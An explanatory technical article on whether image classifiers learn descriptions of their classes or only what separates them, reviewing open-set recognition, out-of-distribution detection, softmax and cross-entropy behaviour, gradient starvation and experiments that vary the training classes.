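# Whether image classifiers recognise classes or only tell known classes apart, and what this means for detecting unseen classes

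## Two ways a classifier could tell classes apart, and why unseen classes test them

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list. Most current classifiers are deep neural networks, which have millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts these weights until the network correctly labels a large set of example pictures. Suppose an engineer trains a network only on photographs of cats and trucks, then gives it a photograph of a dog. The network can only answer "cat" or "truck", and it will very probably answer "cat".

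Two accounts of what the network learned would each explain why it labels the dog a cat. On the recognition account, it learned a description of each class (a cat has fur, whiskers, four legs and a certain build), which an input can fail to fit. The dog is labelled a cat because the description is loose, or because the dog fits both descriptions poorly but "cat" less so. On the discrimination account, the network learned only what separates the two classes in its training labels (the known classes), without a description of either. That may be little more than fur against metal, and the dog has fur. Either kind of network could label every new cat and truck correctly. The difference shows only when the input belongs to an unseen class, meaning one absent from the training labels.

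Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) ran something close to this experiment in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They trained a ResNet-18, a fairly small standard image network, on the airplanes, cats and trucks from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The network told the three classes apart with 95% accuracy. They then tested it on dogs. In a two-dimensional plot, the network's internal representations of dogs lay almost entirely on top of those of cats, and a detector based on distance from the known classes could hardly pick out the dogs. They explain this with the discrimination account, in which a network does not learn the difference between cats and dogs because its training never requires it to tell them apart. The result fits that account well but does not rule out the other, because dogs look like cats and a loose description of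 a cat would also fit dogs.

### From an image to a probability

The network receives a photograph as a grid of numbers and transforms it through a series of layers. The second-to-last layer outputs a list of numbers called features. Dietterich and Guyer (2022), in *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, treat each feature as the output of a pattern detector. In the simplest case, a feature is positive when some pattern is present in the image and zero when it is absent, but some real features respond to combinations of patterns, and some rise when a pattern is missing. The last layer computes one score per class, called a logit, as a weighted sum of the features.

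Suppose a toy version of the cat-and-truck network has three features, for fur, pointed ears and wheels, each equal to 1 if present and 0 if not. The cat logit is 2 × fur + 1 × ears − 2 × wheels, and the truck logit is the negative of the cat logit. A photograph of a cat then has a cat logit of 3 and a truck logit of −3.

Softmax is the function that turns logits into probabilities. It raises the number e to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so that the results are positive and sum to one:

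p(cat) = e³ / (e³ + e⁻³) ≈ 0.998

Only the differences between logits affect the result. A dog with floppy ears has fur but neither of the other two features, so its logits are 2 and −2. The toy network therefore labels it a cat with probability 0.98.

A classifier's error during training is usually measured by cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. If the correct label gets 0.998, the loss is about 0.002. At 0.5 it is 0.69, and at 0.01 it is 4.6, so confident mistakes produce a large loss. Training repeatedly computes this loss on labelled pictures and shifts all the weights, both in the last layer and in the earlier layers that compute the features, in the direction that lowers it.

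A network of this kind is a discriminative classifier. It models p(y|x), the probability of a label given an image, without modelling the images themselves. A generative classifier learns p(x|y), how images of each class look, and uses Bayes' rule to get the label. On the recognition account, an ordinary network is still discriminative, but it has learned some of what a generative classifier would learn. *Exploring Diverse Representations for Open Set Recognition* (2024) attributes the advantage of generative methods to this kind of information, which they retain in addition to what identifies the known classes.

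An attribution map, or saliency map, shows how much each part of an input contributed to the network's output. A simple way to make one is to move a grey patch across a photograph of a cat and record how far the cat logit drops at each position. Other methods compute how sensitive the logit is to each pixel. The result can be laid over the photograph as a heat map, which can help researchers check whether the network based "cat" on the whole animal or on a small area of fur.

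### The problem of the missing answer

Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues drew the contrast between the two accounts in 2013, before it was applied to deep networks. Their paper, *Toward Open Set Recognition*, framed it as a difference between two tasks: classification, in which a system discriminates between a given set of classes, and recognition, in which it knows some classes within a much larger space of things it does not know. They observed that nearly all experiments in computer vision had tested classification, with every test class present in training.

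Their own examples used support vector machines, an older type of classifier that divides the space of features with a flat boundary. If such a machine learns "dog" against birds and frogs, everything on the dog side of the boundary counts as a dog, including a raccoon and including points arbitrarily far from any dog in the training data. They called the region far from all known examples open space, and defined open space risk as the fraction of the territory labelled "dog" that is open space:

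R_O(f) = ∫_O f(x) dx / ∫_S f(x) dx

In this formula, f(x) is 1 where the classifier answers "dog" and 0 elsewhere, O is the open space that it labels "dog", and S is a large ball that contains both O and the dogs from training. They formally define open-set recognition as choosing the classifier that minimises this risk plus a weighted measure of error on the training data. Their remedy added a second boundary, which reduced the region labelled "dog" from half of the space to a slab.

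Later work on deep networks mostly uses a plainer definition. *Open-Set Recognition* (Vaze, Han and colleagues, 2021) defines an open-set system as one that returns, for every input, a probability for each known class and a score for whether the input belongs to any known class. *A Survey on Open-Set Image Recognition* (Sun and Dong, 2023) gives an example with handwritten digits. A system that learned only 0 and 1 should label new 0s and 1s correctly and mark a 2 or a 3 as unknown.

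Softmax cannot give that last answer, because the probabilities of the known classes must sum to one whatever the input shows. The common workaround is to reject an input when its largest probability falls below some threshold. In the toy network, this fails in two ways. First, the dog scored 0.98, well above any sensible threshold, so it would not be rejected. Second, a low top probability can mean either that neither class is present or that both are. A blank wall with no features gets 0.5 for each class, but so does a cat asleep against a truck's wheel with its ears out of sight, because fur and wheels cancel.

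Adding a third label for "anything else" works only if the training examples for that label resemble what will turn up later. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. It handled bottles and cans well, since they resemble cups, but failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to the known classes.

Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, proposed the first widely used method for giving a deep network an "unknown" answer without such examples. They called it OpenMax, and it works on the logits of a network that someone has already trained:

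- For each known class, OpenMax averages the logits of the training images that the network classified correctly. This average serves as the typical pattern for the class. A hammerhead shark, for instance, raises the logits of other sharks and of whales but not of baseballs.
- It measures how far those training images lie from the average, and fits a curve for extreme values (a Weibull distribution) to the largest distances.
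- For a new image, it lowers the highest logits according to how abnormal the image's distance from each class's pattern is. The amount removed becomes the logit of an added "unknown" class, and a softmax runs over the enlarged list.

OpenMax rejects an image if "unknown" is the most probable class or if the highest probability is too low. Bendale and Boult tested it on 50,000 images from 1,000 known classes, 15,000 from unseen classes and 15,000 "fooling" images, which are artificial patterns built to draw a confident label. On a score that balances correct labels against wrong acceptances, OpenMax beat softmax with its best threshold by about 4.3% and the unmodified network by 12.3%. Half of the images it had to reject were artificial, and it did particularly well on those, so the gain on real unseen classes is harder to determine. Bendale and Boult also report that OpenMax tends to accept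 unseen classes that are only fine-grained variants of known ones. OpenMax adds a recognition step to a discriminative network, and that step can only use information that remains in the network's logits.

### A neighbouring task, and how to keep score

Much of the relevant evidence comes from research on out-of-distribution detection, which means flagging inputs that come from a different distribution than the training data. Unseen classes are only one source of such inputs. For example, a pencil drawing of a cat differs from the photographs a classifier was trained on, even if "cat" is one of its known classes. An out-of-distribution detector might reasonably flag the drawing, but an open-set system should label it "cat".

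Open-set recognition and out-of-distribution detection overlap heavily in practice. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) concludes that most work in either field tackles the same problem, detecting new classes. The remaining differences are partly custom. Open-set researchers usually split one dataset by class, for example treating six CIFAR-10 classes as known and four as unseen, and avoid extra training data. Out-of-distribution researchers usually take a whole second dataset as the outliers, often allow extra data, and cover tasks beyond ordinary classification. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) ran leading methods from each field on the other's tests and found that performance on the two correlates strongly. *A Benchmark Protocol and Fairness Analysis Towards Open-Set EEG Seizure Type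 Classification* (2026), which applies open-set recognition to recordings of brain activity, also notes the substantial overlap. Results on out-of-distribution detection therefore count as evidence here, as long as the outliers are new classes rather than altered pictures of known ones.

Both fields report AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Open-world Machine Learning*, describe it as the probability that a random input from the known classes gets a higher "known" score than a random input from outside those classes. Suppose three known-class images score 0.99, 0.95 and 0.70, and two unseen-class images score 0.98 and 0.60. The known-class image scores higher in four of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 4/6, or 0.67. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. For the dogs that Li and colleagues showed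 to their network, the AUROC was 0.537.

AUROC does not depend on a threshold, which makes methods easy to compare, but it does not measure how well a method would perform at the threshold a user picks. It also does not measure whether known-class images got the right label, so open-set studies report ordinary accuracy separately.

### What each account predicts

If a network holds a description of a cat, the features that respond to cats should stay roughly the same when dogs replace trucks in the training list. On the discrimination account, those features should change, because fur separates cats from trucks but not from dogs. *Know Yourself Better* (Xu, Keuper and Kao, 2024) gives a minimal example using coloured shapes. Colour alone separates blue circles from red rectangles, but the network also needs shape once red circles are added as a class. A feature that appears when a new class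 makes it useful is only moderate evidence for discrimination, since a longer list might also make a description more precise. Stronger evidence would be a feature that fails to form when the network doesn't need it to separate the listed classes.

Attribution maps should also differ between the two accounts. On the recognition account, the map for "cat" should cover most of the animal, because a description of a cat includes its legs and tail whether or not another class has them. On the discrimination account, the map should concentrate on separating features, whose values differ between the known classes, and leave out shared features, which those classes have in common. For example, any patch of fur is enough to tell a cat from a truck. If dogs replace trucks as the only other class, fur becomes a shared feature, and the map for the same photograph should move to the muzzle and ears.

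For unseen classes, the most informative test inputs have a feature that separates the known classes but lack nearly all the other features of those classes. For the cat-and-truck network, a fur rug is a good example. A network that had learned a description of a cat would reject the rug because it has no legs, face or body, while a network that relies on fur against metal would confidently accept it as a cat. Xu and colleagues give the similar example of a leopard-patterned jacket, which could fool a network that tells cats from dogs by the pattern of their coats. Li and colleagues suggest that even an airplane could pass as a cat or a dog if it contained a feature that distinguishes the two. The recognition account also allows mistakes, but it predicts them among near relatives of the known classes. The dog was a poor test because it is both furry and catlike, so both accounts predict that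 the network could mistake it for a cat.

A network may fall anywhere between the two accounts. In the coloured-shapes experiment, the network that could classify by colour alone still carried some information about shape. The answer may also depend on which part of the network is examined, since its features or earlier layers can contain information that the weights leading to the logits barely use. The number of classes matters too. Fur is enough to separate cats from trucks, but a network with a thousand classes must also separate cats from foxes, lynxes and many breeds of dog, and the features it uses to do this may together come close to describing a cat. For such a network, the two accounts would lead to the same predictions about most unseen classes. The predictions would differ only for an input that matched a known class on every separating feature but differed from it in other ways.

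## What cross-entropy training rewards and what it leaves free

Over a large training set, the average cross-entropy loss is lowest when the network's probabilities match the true ones. If 70% of the images that look a certain way are cats, the best prediction for such an image is a 0.7 probability of cat. A perfectly trained network would therefore get p(y|x) right for images of the kind it trained on. Bayes' rule shows that this requires less information about what each class looks like than one might expect.

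### A factor common to both classes cancels

For two classes A and B, Bayes' rule gives p(A|x) = p(x|A) p(A) / p(x), and likewise for B. Dividing one equation by the other and taking logarithms gives the log-odds:

log [p(A|x) / p(B|x)] = log [p(x|A) / p(x|B)] + log [p(A) / p(B)]

The last term is a constant that reflects how common the two classes are, and is zero if they are equally common. So the label depends on the image only through the ratio of two densities, which measure how typical the image is of each class. The term p(x), which measures how common such an image is overall, has dropped out. An open-set system needs this information, because p(x) would be low for an image unlike anything in training.

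Suppose both densities contain the same factor h(x), so that p(x|A) = h(x) a(x) and p(x|B) = h(x) b(x). Then h(x) cancels and the ratio is a(x) / b(x). For cats and dogs, h(x) might cover having four legs and two eyes. If an image had none of these features, h(x) would be tiny, but the odds of cat against dog would stay the same.

A small example shows how far this can go. Classes A and B are equally common, and each input consists of two measurements, x₁ and x₂. Both follow Gaussian distributions (bell curves) with a variance of 1, and they are independent within each class. The mean of x₁ is +1 in A and −1 in B, so x₁ is a separating feature. The mean of x₂ is 3 in both classes, so x₂ is a shared feature. Apart from a constant that is the same for both, the log densities are:

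log p(x|A) = −½(x₁ − 1)² − ½(x₂ − 3)²

log p(x|B) = −½(x₁ + 1)² − ½(x₂ − 3)²

Subtracting the second line from the first removes x₂ entirely, and the rest simplifies to log-odds of 2x₁.

An input at (2, −3) has log-odds of 4, so its probability of being A is 1 / (1 + e⁻⁴), or 0.982. But its x₂ value lies six standard deviations from the mean, and its density under A is e^−18.5 times the peak, or about nine billionths of it. An input at (2, 3) is an ordinary member of A, with a density of 61% of the peak. Both inputs get the same probability, so no threshold on it can accept one and reject the other.

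The same holds for a whole unseen class. Suppose its x₁ values follow the same distribution as those of A and B mixed together, while its x₂ values centre on −3. A detector that measured x₂ would pick out this class almost perfectly, but one based on the classifier's highest probability would have an AUROC of exactly 0.5.

The cancellation requires x₂ to be independent of x₁ within each class. If their correlation within each class is 0.5, the best classifier also uses x₂, because x₂ then gives information about the random variation in x₁. The log-odds become 2.67x₁ − 1.33(x₂ − 3). At (2, −3) they are 13.3, so the abnormal value of x₂ makes the classifier more confident in A. A classifier can therefore use a shared feature and still not respond sensibly to abnormal values of it.

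Training on a finite dataset also leaves the network's output free in regions without examples. A training set of ordinary size would contain no example near (2, −3), so the output there would not affect the training loss. A flexible network might output 0.982, 0.5 or something else, depending on how the function it fitted extends beyond the data.

### The same freedom inside the network

Under softmax, the log-odds of two classes equal the difference between their logits. Now take any function g(x) of the image and add its value to every logit. With z_A and z_B for the two logits, the probability of A becomes:

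e^(z_A + g) / (e^(z_A + g) + e^(z_B + g)) = e^(z_A) / (e^(z_A) + e^(z_B))

Adding the same number g to every logit multiplies every term in the softmax by e^g, so the factor cancels. In the cat-and-truck network, the photograph of a cat had logits of 3 and −3. Adding 10 to both gives 13 and 7, but the probability of "cat" is still 0.998 and the loss is the same. With a thousand classes, the loss constrains 999 differences between logits for each image and leaves their common level free.

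Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, connect this freedom to the densities in Bayes' rule. They treat each logit as the logarithm of an unnormalised joint density of image and class, and applying Bayes' rule to these densities gives the softmax. On this reading, every classifier contains an implicit model of how the images of each class look, and adding g(x) to every logit multiplies the densities of all classes by e^g(x). Depending on g, a fur rug could be a very probable or a very improbable image, while every label and class probability stayed the same. Adding g(x) also changes the gradients used in many saliency maps and the maximum logit score, which uses the largest logit to judge whether an input belongs to a known class.

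The gradient of the loss shows why training does not determine whether a classifier recognises classes or only tells them apart. The gradient at a logit is the rate at which the loss changes as that logit rises. For cross-entropy, it equals the network's probability for the class minus the target, which is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The probabilities sum to one and so do the targets, so the gradients over all classes sum to zero. When training pushes one logit up, it therefore pushes the others down by the same total amount, and it never pushes them all in the same direction.

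Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Mechanics*, worked out the consequence for the last layer. If training proceeds in very small steps, the sum of a feature's weights across all the classes keeps its random starting value. Many engineers also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. The sum then decays exponentially towards zero, at a rate that does not depend on the images or their labels. Kunin and colleagues confirmed this on VGG-16, a standard image network, trained on a reduced version of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

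This sum matters because a network could use it to store what its classes have in common. Suppose a feature in the Gaussian example is high when x₂ is close to 3. A network that recognised its classes could give this feature a positive weight for both A and B, so that both logits would fall when x₂ was abnormal. The loss gives the last layer no gradient towards such weights. The common level of the logits can still shift during training because the earlier layers change the features, but this shift is a by-product of learning to separate the classes.

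### How an easy feature crowds out a useful one

Training can also neglect features that distinguish the known classes. Pointed ears help to tell cats from trucks, but a network that has already learned to use fur gains little from them. At the start of training, the cat-and-truck network gives a cat a probability of 0.5, and the gradient at the cat logit is −0.5. Once the weight on fur has reached 2, the probability is 0.982 and the gradient is only −0.018. The weight on pointed ears grows in proportion to the size of this gradient, so it now grows almost thirty times more slowly than at the start. It never quite stops growing, but training may end long before it catches up with the weight on fur.

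*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation. It analysed a case where one feature appears in every example of a class and another in only some. The frequent feature takes away most of the gradient for the rarer one, so the network learns the rarer one more slowly.

In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to separate two crescents of points in a plane. When no straight line could divide the crescents, the network learned a curved boundary that used both horizontal and vertical position. They then moved the crescents slightly, so that a straight line just fitted between them. The network now relied on horizontal position alone, and its boundary ran very close to some of the points. Training for longer, adding weight decay, or changing the optimiser or architecture did not restore the curved boundary.

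They also proved that starvation occurs in a simplified setting, with two classes, two features and a network so wide that its output is approximately a linear function of its weights. Let s₁ and s₂ be the strengths of the two features in the training data, and let z₂ be the network's response to the weaker feature at the end of training. If training couples the two features and s₁ is larger than s₂, then:

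dz₂ / d(s₁²) < 0

Making the strong feature stronger reduces how much the network learns about the weak one, even though the weak one is as informative as before. The proof covers only this setting, so the evidence that the same happens in larger networks is experimental.

One of these experiments trained networks to tell the digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9, using coloured images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Colour agreed with the label in 80 to 90% of the training images but in only 10% of the test images. A quarter of the labels were wrong, so a network that relied on shape could get at most about 75% right. Ordinary training reached 23.7% accuracy on the test images. Pezeshki and colleagues then replaced weight decay with a penalty on large logits. This penalty, which they call spectral decoupling, stops the network from becoming so confident in one feature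 that the gradient for the others disappears. Accuracy rose to 68.4%, close to the 73.0% of a network that saw only grey images.

The penalised network still used colour. On blank coloured images, both networks followed the misleading colour and got 9.4% right. But the penalised network was much less confident, so shape could outweigh colour when a digit was present. This suggests that ordinary training had left usable information about shape unlearned. The gain is probably overestimated, since Pezeshki and colleagues chose the penalty's strength using the test conditions, as they did for the methods they compared it with. In a second test, the task was to classify celebrities' hair colour, and blond men made up under 1% of the training images. A variant of the penalty raised accuracy on the worst-classified group from 40% to 83%, while average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.6%.

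Other groups have observed both the fading gradient and the neglected feature. In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) measured gradients while a network learned to identify toxic online comments. The gradient soon vanished for comments that an easy but unreliable cue classified correctly, but this did not happen in a generative classifier, which must model the whole input. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) made artificial images in which shape and colour each predicted the label perfectly. They trained AlexNet, an early deep image network, on these images and then fitted a simple linear classifier to its internal features to see what information they held. Colour was almost perfectly readable, but shape was much less so, and in some layers it was less readable than before training.

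Neglecting a weaker feature can protect a network from overfitting if the dominant feature also works on the test images, as Pezeshki and colleagues point out. But it can also make an unseen class harder to detect, because that class may share the dominant feature with a known class and differ only in the features the network neglected. For example, a network that has learned fur but not ears lacks one of the few features that distinguish a cat from a fur rug.

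### Keeping the logits and changing the picture

*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) reports an early direct test of how much information about an image the logits leave out. An ordinary network loses information at each layer, which makes it hard to see what was discarded. The network built for this test loses none, because every step can be reversed. It turns an image of d numbers into d outputs. One output per class serves as that class's logit, and the rest, called nuisance variables, play no part in choosing the label. The network misclassified 29.5% of ImageNet's validation images, about the same as a ResNet-18 (30.4%) but more than the larger ResNet-50 (24.7%).

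The test takes the logits of one image and the nuisance variables of another, and runs the network backwards to produce a new picture. If the logits contained a description of the class, the picture should show the object from the first image, perhaps with the background or lighting of the second. On MNIST and ImageNet, the new picture looked like the second image, which supplied the nuisance variables. Jacobsen and colleagues could make a picture show almost any object while keeping all 1,000 logits exactly equal to those of a different image. They found the same failure in an ordinary ResNet-152. That network cannot run backwards, so they gradually adjusted the pixels of one image until its logits approximately matched those of another.

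Many pictures must share the same list of 1,000 logits, because an ImageNet picture contains far more than 1,000 numbers. These pictures count against the recognition account because they include convincing images of other classes, and even a loose description of a cat should not fit a picture of a truck as well as it fits a picture of a cat.

However, a picture that looks like a truck but has the logits of a cat could be a picture of a cat whose visible content was changed without affecting the logits, or a picture of a truck with faint alterations that pushed the logits towards "cat". The second description matches the better-known adversarial examples, where tiny changes to an image flip its label. Jacobsen and colleagues note that both descriptions can apply to the same picture, depending on which original one starts from. Their result therefore shows that a high cat logit does not require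 anything that looks like a cat, but not that the logits ignore the cat's appearance in ordinary photographs.

A synthetic task shows the insensitivity more clearly. Each input is a point in 100 dimensions, and the network classifies it as lying on a sphere of radius 1 or one of radius 10. The invertible network reached 100% accuracy, yet Jacobsen and colleagues could move points from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing its output. They also describe a simple classifier with the same flaw, which calculates the distance from the centre using only 99 of the 100 coordinates. Those 99 are enough to classify the test points perfectly, but even a large change in the last coordinate has no effect on the output.

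They explain the failure with mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Let y be the label, x the image, z_s the logits and z_n the nuisance variables. Because the network loses nothing:

I(y; x) = I(y; z_s) + I(y; z_n | z_s)

The last term is the information the nuisance variables add about the label when the logits are already known. Cross-entropy training increases only I(y; z_s). Once the logits predict the label well, the last term is close to zero, but the nuisance variables may still hold a complete second copy of the class information. This happened on MNIST, where a separate classifier given only the nuisance variables had a test error of 0.34%, slightly lower than the logits' 0.39%.

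To prevent this, Jacobsen and colleagues proposed independence cross-entropy. A second classifier is trained to predict the label from the nuisance variables, while the main network is trained to prevent it from doing so. Another term in the loss reduces the dependence between the nuisance variables and the logits. With this loss, the second classifier's error on MNIST rose to 27.7%, while the error of the logits stayed at 0.38%. Swapping nuisance variables now changed a digit's style but not its class.

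They also tested the loss on digits with an added clue to the label. In one version the clue was a single pixel whose position gave away the digit, and they removed it at test time. In the other it was the texture of the background, which they assigned at random at test time. All the networks made almost no errors while the clue was reliable. Without it, their error rates were:

| Network and loss | Pixel clue removed | Texture clue randomised |
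|---|---|---|
| ResNet, cross-entropy | 73.8% | 87.8% |
| Invertible network, cross-entropy | 57.1% | 73.7% |
| Invertible network, independence cross-entropy | 34.7% | 60.0% |

The new loss helped considerably, but an error rate of 34.7% is still very high for handwritten digits with only one pixel removed. The loss also addresses only part of the problem of unseen classes. Its second classifier predicts the labels of known classes, so it can reveal a feature that separates those classes but is missing from the logits. A feature that all known classes share would not help predict those labels, so the loss does not train the network to include it in the logits.

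### Discarding is allowed but not required

A network can keep or discard shared features without increasing its loss. Whether it has to discard them depends on other assumptions about training.

Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, argue that the loss of shared features is inevitable when every training image comes from one domain, such as X-rays. Knowing that an image is an X-ray does not help to tell one disease from another, and they prove that the learned features then contain no information about the domain. Their proof assumes a training loss that penalises all the information the network retains about the image. Ordinary cross-entropy has no such penalty, and they acknowledge that real training may not compress information that far. One of their own results suggests that this information is only partly lost. At a threshold that accepted 95% of medical images,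 models trained on medical images also accepted 53% of handwritten digits. That is a very poor result for such different images, but the models would have accepted about 95% of the digits if nothing in them distinguished digits from medical images.

In *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process*, Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024) assume that a set of hidden factors generates each image and that each class forms a cluster around its own typical values of these factors. They prove that a network with the lowest possible cross-entropy loss recovers all the factors, up to a linear transformation, if the differences between the cluster centres span every direction in the space of factors. This condition means that no factor can have the same typical value in every class. The result is therefore consistent with the Gaussian example, which doesn't meet the condition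 because its two classes differ only in x₁. Adding classes can help to meet the condition, because a new class can differ from the others in a feature they shared.

In their experiments, information also survived training where the theorem does not guarantee it. They trained networks to name the shape in simple rendered scenes, then used a linear model to read other properties from the features. In one dataset, the object's size as predicted from a ResNet-18's features had a correlation of 0.99 with its true size, compared with 0.21 when predicted from the pixels. They did not compare these features with those of an untrained network. Hermann and Lampinen did, for properties unrelated to the label, and found that these could be read less accurately after training than before, but still well above chance. So networks keep some information that the labels do not require, but a property that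 a linear model can read from the features may still have little influence on the logits.

Several other things determine what a network keeps:

- **Initialisation and architecture.** In Hermann and Lampinen's networks, colour was easier to read than shape, and shape easier than texture, before any training. When two of these predicted the label equally well, the trained network favoured the one that had been easier to read at the start.
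- **Augmentation.** Engineers often train on randomly altered copies of each image. If the alterations change the colours, colour no longer predicts the label reliably and the network has to use something else.
- **Weight decay.** It shrinks the weights that the loss leaves alone, including the part of each last-layer weight that is common to all classes.

The function a network computes does not determine what its features contain. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2026) found that networks with two linear layers can compute the same function with very different internal representations. The networks had to use task-specific representations only when they also had to meet another requirement, such as robustness to noise in the weights. Experiments are therefore needed to find out how much a particular network has learned about cats.

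## How the learned features change when the training classes change

Xu and colleagues ran the simplest test of whether a network represents a class differently when the other training classes change, using small drawings of a single coloured shape on a black background. In the first experiment, E1, the known classes were blue circles and red rectangles. The second, E2, added red circles, so colour alone no longer separated the known classes. Blue rectangles were the unseen class in both experiments. Each class had 100 training images and 50 test images.

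Xu and colleagues tested how much each network had learned about shape by freezing its early layers and retraining the later ones to tell circles from rectangles in outline drawings without colour fill. The more layers they froze, the more the result depended on what the network had learned from the coloured shapes. They also scored blue rectangles against the known classes in three ways. The softmax score is the highest class probability. The Mahalanobis score measures the distance from an image's features to the nearest class average. The feature norm measures the overall size of the features, which tends to be larger for known classes.

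| Measure | E1 (two classes) | E2 (three classes) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on known classes | 100% | 95.33% |
| Accuracy on outlines, first layer frozen | 72.75% | 83.33% |
| Accuracy on outlines, all but the last layer frozen | 62% | 72% |
| AUROC, softmax | 0.982 | 0.991 |
| AUROC, Mahalanobis | 0.897 | 0.915 |
| AUROC, feature norm | 0.811 | 0.970 |

Adding the third class made shape easier to recover and blue rectangles easier to detect, as the discrimination account predicts. The gain in the softmax score is too small to mean much with only 50 unseen images, but the gain in the feature norm is large.

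The E1 results also count against a strict version of that account. The E1 network could separate its training classes without using shape, yet its features still gave 62% accuracy on outlines, against 50% for guessing. It also gave known images a higher softmax score than blue rectangles in 98.2% of pairs. If it had used only colour, it could not have distinguished blue rectangles from blue circles, and the AUROC would have been about 0.5.

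This is weaker support for the recognition account than it may seem, because shape, like colour, separates the two classes in E1. Suppose colour is +1 for blue and −1 for red, shape is +1 for a circle and −1 for a rectangle, and the log-odds of "blue circle" are colour + shape. A blue circle then has log-odds of 2 and a probability of 0.88. A blue rectangle has log-odds of 0 and a probability of 0.5, because its colour points to one class and its shape to the other. The network can therefore reject the rectangle by using both separating features, without any description of a blue circle. A blue circle on a white background would be a harder test, because the black background is common to both known classes and so does not separate them.

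It is also unclear how much the E1 network learned about shape. The circles had a radius of 10 to 30 pixels, while the rectangles had sides of 10 to 30 pixels, so an average circle covered more than three times the area of an average rectangle. A network that only measured the amount of blue would be less sure about blue rectangles. This might explain why both networks scored only 50% on the outlines before any retraining, even though the softmax score worked so well. Some of the information about shape may also have existed before training, as it did in Hermann and Lampinen's untrained networks, but Xu and colleagues did not test an untrained network.

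### Which sufficient feature a network picks

Colour and shape predicted the label equally well in E1, so usefulness can't explain why the network relied more on colour. *Sometimes less is more* (October 2026) distinguishes a feature's predictivity, the share of examples in which it matches the label, from its availability, how easily a network can extract and use it. Availability is harder to define precisely, and researchers have proposed several definitions.

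*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) calls a feature simpler if the boundary that best separates the classes using that feature needs fewer straight pieces. On artificial data with one simple and one complex feature, the networks used only the simple one, and changing the complex one did not affect their output.

Hermann and Lampinen showed in the same year that a network can rely on an easy feature even when a more difficult one predicts the label better. Their inputs were strings of 32 binary digits. One half of each string carried a feature that a single layer could extract, and the other half carried one that required a non-linear combination of digits. The difficult feature matched the label 90% of the time, but the network relied more on the easy feature even when it matched the label only 80% of the time. The difficult feature could be read reliably from the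 network's last hidden layer only when the network was using it to classify.

These results are more extreme than those of E1, where some information about shape remained. How hard the neglected feature is to extract probably explains the difference, since an image network can tell a circle from a rectangle fairly easily.

Whether a network neglects a useful feature also depends on how it is trained. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, used a standard test in which each image joins a handwritten digit to a CIFAR-10 photograph. Either half is enough to predict the label, but ordinarily trained networks ignore the photograph. Yunis trained networks in successive rounds with a modified form of gradient descent designed to make them learn different features. The middle layers of networks from later rounds held substantially more information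 about the photograph than those from early rounds, so networks can learn this information even though ordinary training does not lead them to.

### Adding classes of photographs

Researchers can rarely know which features a new class of photographs will require, so they vary the number of classes instead. Xu and colleagues used CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs whose 100 classes belong to 20 broader categories. They divided the classes into five groups, each with one class from every category. For example, the aquatic mammals are beaver, dolphin, otter, seal and whale, and each group contains one of them. The last group, which includes the whale, served as the unseen classes.

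Networks were trained on one, two, three or four groups of 20 classes, with another group held out as unseen. A network trained on one group only has to tell a beaver from fish, flowers and furniture, but one trained on four must also tell it from a dolphin, an otter and a seal. As the number of training groups grew, the AUROC for the unseen group rose, while accuracy on the known classes stayed about the same. Accuracy at classifying the unseen classes also rose, which suggests that networks trained on more classes had learned features that were useful beyond those classes.

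In this experiment, adding training classes also adds classes to be recognised, so the detection task changes. Dietterich and Guyer kept the task fixed. They picked 10 known classes and 10 unseen classes at random from CIFAR-100, then trained one network on the known classes alone and another on the known classes plus the remaining 80, which they called auxiliary classes. For both networks, the detection score was the maximum logit over the 10 known classes only. Over five random splits, training on the auxiliary classes raised the mean AUROC from 0.757 to 0.886.

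Dietterich and Guyer also compared the features learned with and without auxiliary classes. They called a feature active on an image when its value exceeded a threshold, set separately for each network so that 40% of all values counted as active. Without auxiliary classes, most features were active on 30 to 50% of the known-class images, and none on fewer than 20%. With auxiliary classes, many more features were active on only a small share of the images, and five were active on at most 2%. These features had become more specialised, which fits the idea that a network learns finer distinctions when it needs them to predict its training labels. However, 20 features became active on at least 70% of the images, and they did not determine what the classifier used these features for.

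Better features may explain only part of the gain in AUROC. Training also pushes down the logits of the 10 known classes on auxiliary images. If dolphins are auxiliary and whales are unseen, the network has learned to give low "beaver" and "seal" logits to images that look much like whales. With 80 of the 100 classes in the auxiliary set, most unseen classes would have resembled at least one auxiliary class. The experiment therefore shows that a longer class list helps with unseen classes similar to those on the list, but it may overstate the benefit for classes unlike any of them.

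### Keeping the images and changing the labels

Training on more classes also means training on more images. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, so the auxiliary classes raised the total from 5,000 to 45,000. Xu and colleagues' networks were trained on 10,000 images with one group and 40,000 with four. E2 also had more images than E1, with 300 compared to 200.

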